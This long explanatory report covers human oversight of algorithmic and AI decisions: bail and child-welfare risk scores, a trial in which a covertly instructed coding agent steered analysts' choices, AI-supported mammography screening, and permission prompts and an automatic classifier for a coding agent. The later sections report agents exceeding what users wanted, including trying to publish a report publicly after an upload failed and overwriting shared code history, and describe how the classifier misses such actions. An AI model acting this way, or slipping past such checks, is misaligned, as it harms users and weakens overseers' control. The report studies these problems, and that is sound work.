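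They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Below the highest scores, overestimates made little difference to their decisions. The recalculated score is also still a prediction, though a better one than the faulty score, and most of the errors were small. Even so, this is evidence that people can catch a model's mistakes when the stakes are high.

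De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the caller's account and look up the family's records themselves, where they could find a past case that the tool had recorded as zero. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, which won't be true of later recruits. Both explanations are guesses, since the researchers couldn't vary these conditions.

The bail and child-welfare studies are compatible. A hotline worker who finds a missing record knows of a specific error in the score, as does a handler with a list of stolen forms, but a judge who feels that a defendant is dangerous usually doesn't.

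### An agent that took sides by coin flip

In both of those studies, one prediction was better than the other, but in much expert work several answers are defensible, and overriding the model means choosing a different reasonable one. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether experts working with an AI agent still make such choices themselves or leave them to the agent.

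Fifty analysts with experience in estimating cause and effect worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to estimate the benefits of an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end it. They faced four choices of method, and *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two options for each. For example, an analyst could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

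A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the instructions.

In Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time on the four choices of method. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so they would have agreed with it about 50% of the time if it had had no influence on them. The paper also expresses this effect as a difference, with analysts choosing an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

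The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent also influenced the recommendation indirectly. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, the sides the agent took on the earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A manager would miss most of this influence by checking only the final recommendation or by approving each of the agent's commands.

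On 77% of the choices, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when the agent disagreed with a position the analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the AI's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the AI in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the AI's. People are often unaware of such influence even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which a manipulated asking price swayed estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the estate agents mostly denied it.

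The trial measures the agent's influence on analysts, not their errors. Both options were defensible on every choice, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the 86% is not a rate of automation bias. It may even be sensible to accept a colleague's suggestion when two methods are equally good. The problem arises when many analysts do this, because the agent chose the same five options in 91% of test runs when it had no instructions to take a side. An organisation that asks ten analysts for independent opinions could get the same choices from all of them.

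The 86% figure may not hold elsewhere. The study used a single task with synthetic data, and the researchers told the agent to argue for one side, which it might do less strongly by default. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, adds that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects people are easier to influence on work that matters less to them.

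### Who may override, and why

People who override well are hard to identify, so it would be hard to give the power to override only to them, as the bail results might suggest. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges were better than the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to show which ones. Suppose an insurer checks 40 of a handler's overrides and finds that 24, or 60%, were right. The standard error is about 8 points, so the handler may be no better than chance. The insurer would need about 100 checked overrides for 60% to be two standard errors above half.

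It may be easier to base the rule on the reason for the override. A handler could overrule the model on his own if he can name a fact it lacks or a wrong input, but would need a colleague's agreement if he reads the same evidence differently. This is an inference from the bail and child-welfare results, and neither study tested such a rule.

An organisation can also make overrides harder in one direction only. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to drop a high-risk report but not to investigate a low-risk one, presumably because missing a child in danger is worse than an unnecessary visit. An insurer might require a second signature to refuse a claim the model recommends paying, but not to pay one it recommends refusing. The extra step also discourages good overrides, including those that correct a faulty score.

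If the model produces a number, such as an estimated repair cost, the insurer can let handlers adjust it within limits. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Limits also cap the damage from a bad adjustment. However, a handler who knows a decisive fact that the model doesn't take into account may need to make a larger adjustment than the limits allow, and would then have to decide the case without the model.

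The wording of a model's output also affects people's decisions. In June 2011, Kentucky added recommendations about when not to set money bail to the risk predictions that judges already saw for each defendant. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports Albright's finding that the judges' decisions changed although the predictions did not. An insurer that replaces "93% likely to be valid" with "pay" may therefore see fewer overrides of the same model.

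Written reasons are useful only if someone can check them. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges who cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. The analysts in Anthropic's trial left the agent out of their explanations. An insurer learns very little from "suspicious claim", but a colleague can verify "the vet's practice reported form 2207 stolen on Tuesday". For choices with no correct answer, KIberblick suggests that people note which way they lean before they ask the agent, then record which alternatives it proposed and which they examined themselves. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that the agent could make the best case for each option, or ask for the expert's view first.

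The insurer then has to find out which overrides were right. It can investigate random samples of claims where handlers followed the model and claims where they overrode it, ideally using an investigator who doesn't know which is which. The samples must include refused claims, because otherwise the insurer won't learn whether those refusals were right.

Suppose that in one quarter the insurer checks 300 overrides and finds that 102, or 34%, were right. Of the 60 that cited stolen forms, 54 were right, but only 48 of the 240 that cited a general suspicion were. Forbidding all overrides because of the low overall rate would also block the reliable ones that cited stolen forms. The insurer should instead add the stolen form numbers to the filter in front of the model and require a second opinion for overrides based on suspicion. Handlers will then override the model less often, and a smaller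 share of their remaining overrides may be right, because the filter will already catch the claims with stolen forms.

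## What happens when a whole workflow is tested, as in breast cancer screening?

Most experiments described so far tested a single step, such as whether people follow a model's advice. A hospital that introduces a model may change several steps at once, including how many people read each image, what they see and who decides. Researchers have tested whole workflows in breast cancer screening, in studies that together cover more than 600,000 women.

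In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Difficult or disputed cases can go to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests. Screening finds cancer in only about 5 or 6 of every 1,000 women, so most of the work is confirming that normal images are normal. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings.

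Errors in screening also come to light more reliably than errors in insurance or bail. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and cancer registries record many of the cases that screening missed. An interval cancer is one found after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. In 20–30% of them, the earlier mammogram showed highly suspicious signs, so better reading could have caught some.

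### Two readers only for the riskiest mammograms

The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to a workflow with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. The workflow routed mammograms by this score, with one radiologist reading those scored 1 to 9 and two reading those scored 10.

The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the program could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists read the image without the marks before switching them on. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists made every final decision. Before each session they rolled a die to choose which group's mammograms to read, so the same 16 people read mammograms from both groups.

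The researchers showed radiologists the scores to influence them, expecting fewer false alarms on low-risk mammograms and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones. This could have backfired, since the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had counted the AI's evidence twice. But the radiologists in MASAI didn't simply obey the program. They recalled only 38.9% of the women whose scores were in the top 1% (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

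The trial produced three analyses. The first, by Lång and colleagues, was a safety check on 80,033 women. The researchers could have stopped the trial if detection with AI had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The detection rate with AI was 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 under standard reading, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

Hernström and colleagues then analysed the whole trial. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 29% more than the 5.0 found by standard reading (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists recalled 83 more women in the AI group than in the standard group (1,110 against 1,027), but only 7 more who did not have cancer (772 against 765).

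The radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, 61,248 compared with 109,692. This reduction comes almost entirely from the routing rule, which sent about 92% of mammograms to one reader. If the riskiest 20% had gone to two readers instead of the riskiest 7%, with nothing else changed, the reduction would have been about 38%. The researchers counted readings but didn't measure how long the readings took.

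The first analysis helps explain why removing so many second readings did so little harm. Among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, screening found six cancers, or about one in 5,000 women. Among the 2,875 with a score of 10, it found 208, or about one in 14.

The third analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), compared interval cancers, the trial's main outcome. The trial had a non-inferiority design, meaning it tested whether the new workflow was at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the reading the AI would save.

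Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for women screened without it, a reduction of 12%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Because 18% is below the 20% limit, the AI workflow narrowly passed the test. The result doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, since it is also compatible with a small increase.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

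MASAI is strong evidence that this workflow can replace double reading in this programme, but it can't show which part of the workflow produced the results, because the scores, marks and routing all changed together. The trial had no group with two readers using the AI's marks and no group with the AI alone.

### A reader that the radiologists can't see

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women at a hospital in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI program from the company Lunit each read every mammogram without seeing the others' answers. If any of the three found a mammogram suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case while looking at the AI's output and decided whether to recall the woman.

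Every woman in the study had all three readings instead of being randomised, so the researchers could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have sent to the discussion.

| First readers | Cancers found |
| --- | --- |
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI would therefore have found 4% more cancers. It would also have reduced recalls by 4%, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) note in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Keeping the second radiologist as well would have found eight more cancers but required 55,581 extra readings, or about 7,000 readings per additional cancer.

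The AI alone was almost as good as two radiologists at picking out the cases to discuss, which supports the capability view. But two radiologists still decided whom to recall, so this wasn't a test of fully automatic screening. The results for the combinations were also calculated from readings made under the old routine. A radiologist who knows that no colleague will read the same image may become more careful, or recall more women to be safe.

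### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

PRAIM, by Eisemann and colleagues, is by far the largest of these studies. Its analysis included 461,818 women, and 119 radiologists took part across 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could use either ordinary software or a viewer with AI made by Vara, which had staff on the research team.

The viewer tagged the least suspicious mammograms, more than half of the total, as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be normal, the viewer showed a warning and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then change the decision or keep it.

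Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 2.5% lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

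The adjustment matters a lot here because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, and they could see the "normal" tags in their case list before choosing. Some read the tagged cases in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because, for part of the study, the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once, and notes made in it didn't display properly alongside colleagues' notes at consensus meetings.

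This habit can make a useful AI look useless. Suppose that 6,000 of 10,000 mammograms are tagged "normal" and contain no cancers, while the other 4,000 contain 60, and that radiologists find all 60 with or without the AI viewer. If they use the AI viewer for 5,000 of the tagged mammograms and 2,000 of the others, they find 30 cancers among 7,000 women with AI, or 4.3 per 1,000, and 30 among 3,000 without it, or 10 per 1,000. The AI would seem to more than halve the detection rate, although it had no effect.

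Eisemann and colleagues learned of the habit while collecting data and changed their analysis plan. For each mammogram, they estimated how likely the radiologists were to use the AI, given who the radiologists were and whether the mammogram had a "normal" tag. They then gave the most weight to mammograms that could easily have ended up in either group.

Before the adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned an increase in recalls into a slight decrease. The tags gave the AI group more of the easy images, so they can't explain its higher recalls. A likelier explanation is that radiologists who recall many women also used the AI more.

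The researchers checked their method with a comparison that should have shown no effect, and it showed a difference of only 0.8%. But the uncertainty was about 10% in either direction, and no adjustment can correct for factors that nobody recorded. PRAIM makes it more plausible that AI helps in ordinary practice, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than MASAI.

### The same software as a third reader

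A hospital can also keep both radiologists and add the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15,356 women at six German sites. The study used a version of Transpara that, according to its maker, has the same algorithm as MASAI's. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and every mammogram with an AI score of 10 went to a consensus meeting, even if both radiologists had cleared it.

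The three readers found 115 cancers, ten more than the two radiologists would have found. But consensus cases rose from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838. That is about 15 extra recalls for each extra cancer, compared with about one for each extra cancer in MASAI. In another third-reader study, by Ng and colleagues, a single radiologist reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged, and detection rose by 7%.

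In Korea's national programme, only one radiologist reads each mammogram. AI-STREAM, a prospective study there, compared reading with and without AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that cancer detection was 5.70 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without.

| Study | The AI's place | How the researchers compared | Cancers found | Women recalled | Radiologists' work |
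| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MASAI | Sends mammograms to one or two readers and marks suspicious areas | Random assignment | +29% | +8%, could be chance | 44% fewer readings |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaces one of two readers | Same women, calculated | +4% | −4% | One first reading instead of two |
| PRAIM | Tags normal cases and warns readers | Radiologists chose, adjusted | +18% | −2.5%, could be chance | Still two readings |
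| Lehnen and colleagues | Joins two readers as a third | Same women | +9.5% | +22% | 61% more consensus cases |
| AI-STREAM | Supports a single reader | Not randomised | +14% | No significant change | Still one reading |

The rows differ in more than where the AI is used. Sweden recalls far fewer women than Germany, so the contrast between MASAI and the third-reader study may partly reflect national recall practices. Comparisons within one study avoid this problem. Lehnen and colleagues calculated that replacing one radiologist with the AI would have found about 110 cancers with 704 recalls. With the same software and the same women, using the AI as a third reader instead found about five more cancers and led to 134 more recalls.

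Ciurescu and colleagues describe a Danish simulation with a similar result. Sensitivity, workload and the number of disagreements to settle depended on whether the algorithm replaced the first reader, the second or both. In actual use, recalls fell by 20% after Denmark's Capital Region introduced AI, but rose by 13% after a Spanish programme did. Both figures come from before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed. Ciurescu and colleagues think recalls depend on the threshold and on how radiologists settle disagreements with the AI, not on the algorithm.

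The quality of the software matters as well as its place in the workflow. Older detection software also marked suspicious areas for radiologists, as Transpara does, but Lång and colleagues write that it increased false positives and that screening programmes ultimately couldn't justify using it.

However, a newer model can get better at flagging the cancers radiologists already find without getting better at flagging the ones they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares an old and a new version of a program on past mammograms. The new version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%.

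### Why an average of the trials misleads

Ciurescu and colleagues combined results from MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and found that detection rose by an average of 13% with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 17% fewer cancers detected to 55% more. They advise against using the average as a single figure for how much AI improves detection. The interval is wide because there are only three studies and their results differ.

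The studies disagree partly because they tested different workflows. In MASAI the AI reduced the number of readers for most women, in ScreenTrustCAD it replaced one reader, and in AI-STREAM it helped the only reader. Averaging their results would not describe a workflow that any hospital could introduce. AI-STREAM is more relevant to programmes with one reader per mammogram, while MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD are more relevant to those with two.

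Five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, show an average increase of 22%, with a confidence interval from 8% to 37%. That interval accounts only for chance. If radiologists improved over the same years, or if hospitals published mainly their successes, all five studies could be wrong in the same direction. Ciurescu and colleagues therefore rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, and that of MASAI alone as moderate.

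### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can harm a woman by leading to surgery or other treatment she didn't need. Estimates of how common it is in breast screening range from about 10% to more than 50% (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*). A workflow that finds more cancers could just be finding more of these slow-growing ones.

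PRAIM gives some reason for concern about overdiagnosis. It found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but 0.6 per 1,000 were in situ, meaning that they hadn't spread into the surrounding tissue. Such cancers are more likely to be harmless. MASAI is more reassuring, since 53 of its 76 extra cancers were invasive. It also found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be overdiagnosed. But among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased the most, from 67 to 100.

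The interval cancers in MASAI don't settle whether AI mostly finds cancers earlier or mostly adds overdiagnosis. The trial's rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The other 65 or so may be cancers that the next screening round would have found, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier, but they may also include cancers that would never have caused harm. Later rounds should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI mostly finds them earlier, whereas the group's total will stay higher if AI mostly adds overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis would also inflate the figure for sensitivity, because every harmless cancer found counts as a success.

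We also don't know whether the AI workflow saves lives. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the three MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer. Supporters can point to the interval cancers, of which fewer were invasive in the AI group (75 compared with 89) and fewer were larger than two centimetres (38 compared with 48). These differences favour the AI workflow, but the numbers are small and the researchers present them only as descriptive.

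### Other hospitals and other readers

Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* lists among the reasons why MASAI's results may not carry over to other places that the trial tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine, and that radiologists at a single centre read all the images. It also notes that most of these radiologists had more than five years' experience, and that those with two years or less were not allowed to read alone. PRAIM partly addresses these concerns because it included machines from five manufacturers and didn't exclude any radiologists for inexperience, but it wasn't randomised.

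The same AI program can give very different results on another hospital's equipment. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a British screening programme where using the manufacturer's threshold would have meant recalling 48.3% of women. Local adjustment cut the recall rate to 13.0%, but a software update on the mammography machines then roughly tripled it. A hospital that copied MASAI's rule without checking it on its own images could immediately lose the saving in work.

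Radiologists also change as they work with AI. Cancer detection in MASAI was 20% higher with AI in the first analysis and 29% higher in the full one. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the program. But Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists who come to regard the AI as safe may rely on it too much. They may also lose some of their own skill, as a study of colonoscopy suggests.

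Randomised trials have enrolled women in Norway (planned enrolment 150,000), the United States (400,000) and Czechia (8,000). In Italy, a guideline panel already suggests using AI to decide which mammograms need a second reader, according to Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026) in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

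## Where should people sit when an AI agent takes hundreds of actions?

A radiologist reading a mammogram makes one decision, but an AI agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one task. Suppose an insurer asks a coding agent to merge duplicate customer records in its claims system. The agent reads files, writes a script, tries it on a copy of the data, fixes it and changes the live database. Most of these actions are harmless, but a few could destroy records that the insurer can't restore.

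If the agent takes 300 actions and an engineer spends ten seconds approving each, the approvals take 50 minutes. Ten seconds is enough to read a short command, but often not enough to work out what it will do to the database. At two minutes each, the approvals would take ten hours, and the engineer might as well merge the records herself. She may also have four other agents running. She can review only a small part of what the agents do, so the insurer has to decide which actions she should review.

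### A week's output that takes 424 hours to read

The October 2026 study of Anthropic's staff by Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, the agents employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour employees worked. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person's input. The share of sessions that employees devoted to managing agents, which the study calls meta-work, rose from 10% to 22%.

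The study also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) compares the estimates with a 40-hour week.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
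| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who read for 40 hours a week would get through about 9% of the output, and even reading for all 168 hours would not be enough to keep up. This estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is too fast for checking code or a contract. But much of what an agent writes is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read.

The 80% figure is harder to interpret. An agent that finishes at 6 p.m. and gets its next instruction at 9 a.m. the next day has waited 15 hours, but not necessarily because people were too busy to answer it. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Anthropic is also an unusual employer, since it makes the agents, and one employee described constant pressure to use them for everything.

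Code quality hasn't visibly declined as engineers read less. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. This is reassuring, but engineers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and they may notice fewer problems when they read less.

### Forty interruptions an hour

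People lose some of their attention to requests that could have waited. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to a group of children, where the child who needs a juice box opened sounds as desperate as the one with a bleeding finger. An engineer running eight agents that each ask five questions an hour gets a question every 90 seconds on average. If only four of the 40 questions are urgent, she would do better to answer those immediately and the rest together at the end of the hour, but she can't tell which are urgent without reading them all.

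Researchers described this problem long before language models existed. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) sets out what a machine needs to work well with people. Hochstein picks out two of these requirements. The machine needs a model of what the people around it are doing and believe, and it must infer their current state and intentions from their behaviour. Without these it can't judge whether a question is worth an interruption, whereas a human colleague who sees someone on the phone to a customer will usually wait.

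*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) gives two basic conditions. People must be able to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily. For the insurer, this could mean that each question comes with a note on how long it can wait and what the agent will do if nobody answers.

Some of Anthropic's staff have built an agent that sorts the requests of other agents. This saves the engineer's attention, but like any routing rule, it can interrupt the engineer for a trivial request or hold an urgent one until the end of the hour.

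### From permission prompts to an automatic check

Anthropic's Claude Code long relied on permission prompts, which ask a person to approve a single action before the agent takes it. In Manual mode, which still uses these prompts, the agent can freely read the files in its project but stops to ask before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

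Users who tire of answering permission prompts can write an allow-rule, which approves a whole class of actions in advance. A narrow rule might let the agent run the project's tests. A rule that lets it run any Python program permits far more than it appears to, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for commands, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes many of these rules as practically unlimited. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off altogether. Many sessions therefore ran without the action-by-action human approval that the prompts were meant to provide.

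*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Missing or poorly informed review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files, with a few involving both. The reports only cover cases where agents did damage, so they don't show how risky it is to switch the prompts off.

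On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. In this mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews many of the actions that a person used to approve. Auto mode has since become the standard starting mode for sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor.

*Choose a permission mode* also gives the order in which the system decides. The user's own rules apply first, but the system suspends very broad allow-rules. The agent can then read files and edit those in its project folder without further checks, except for a few such as its own settings. The classifier reviews everything else, including most commands and network access. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task.

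The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination, and organisations can add to this list. A user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the system goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running unattended, it skips the blocked action and carries on with its work.

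The agent's search for another way can cause trouble. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public website. The classifier blocked this, and the agent asked the user what to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that an agent can also do more than the task called for while staying within all its permissions.

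### What the classifier gets wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents that its staff were using, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. At that rate, false alarms alone would reach the limit of 20 in a session after about 5,000 actions. But false alarms don't come at random. Repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks some fact about the company's systems, such as that the company owns a certain server.

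The classifier missed more of the actions it should have stopped. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows whether he would have agreed, but even a better model would have to guess if the request was vague. This is the same kind of missing information as the handler's phone call about the stolen invoice forms.

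Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, and the results of the actions. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on the test of overreaching actions. This gives some support to the systems view, because the same model performed differently depending on what it was shown.

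### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure.

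But careful reviewers would also have a high approval rate if nearly all the commands were safe. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands. You can't tell from the approval rate alone whether anyone is paying attention, just as you can't tell from how often claims handlers override a model.

Rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting a command. In Claude Code, users reject a plan by choosing to keep planning and saying what should change, so they may reject a safe plan because it lacks a step. Plans are easier to judge than commands, too. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show a bare command on one line, the least informative way to present an action.

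The two rates don't show which kind of approval catches more, either. In a task with one plan and 300 prompts, a 3% rejection rate means nine rejected commands, compared with an average of 0.39 rejected plans. But the rates do suggest that users reviewing a plan often have something to add. One correction to the plan, such as telling the agent to leave closed accounts alone, may make dozens of later commands unnecessary.

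### One dangerous command per tester

To test attention more directly, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous.

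Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
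| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person approve whatever the check lets through would have added little with these testers. The check and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the check missed, less than half their overall rate.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't establish whether individual testers got worse.

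The difference is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The main doubt is whether these people behave like engineers at work, since they had no stake in the code. An engineer who would have to spend her weekend restoring a deleted database has more reason to read the prompt. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that can run for hours without stopping to ask.

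Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the check blocked in this experiment. That matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% from March suggests the classifier wasn't close to blocking everything, but that figure comes from an earlier version and a different set of actions.

### Players who expected trouble

People did much better in a browser game that asked them to approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 plays. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats, compared with 13.6% for the testers.

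The commands and the people differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the most striking difference was in what people expected. The players knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. The testers came to one after a run of ordinary prompts. People seem able to recognise many dangerous commands when they are looking for them, but most seem to stop looking when nearly everything is safe.

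Even the players didn't read everything in front of them. Some commands looked routine, and only the log just above the prompt showed they were dangerous. Players approved about half of these.

Suspicion also led players to block safe commands, including a routine one for clearing out old build files, which they blocked 45% of the time. Although 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. At work, where perhaps one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an engineer who blocked a fifth of the safe commands would stop about 200 harmless actions for each dangerous one that came up, which nobody would tolerate for long.

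Designers can't make real commands as dangerous as those in the game, but they can show fewer prompts and reserve them for suspicious actions. Auto mode's fallback does this to some extent, because a user prompted after three blocked actions has good reason to read the prompt. Neither the experiment nor the game tested whether people read such prompts.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It examined sessions that its safety system had flagged for review in May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A grade of 7 meant serious damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the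 flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

These sessions are closer to real work than the testers' sessions, but the comparison between modes is weaker because users chose their own. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on live systems, where mistakes are more serious. People who agree to share their data may also differ from those who don't.

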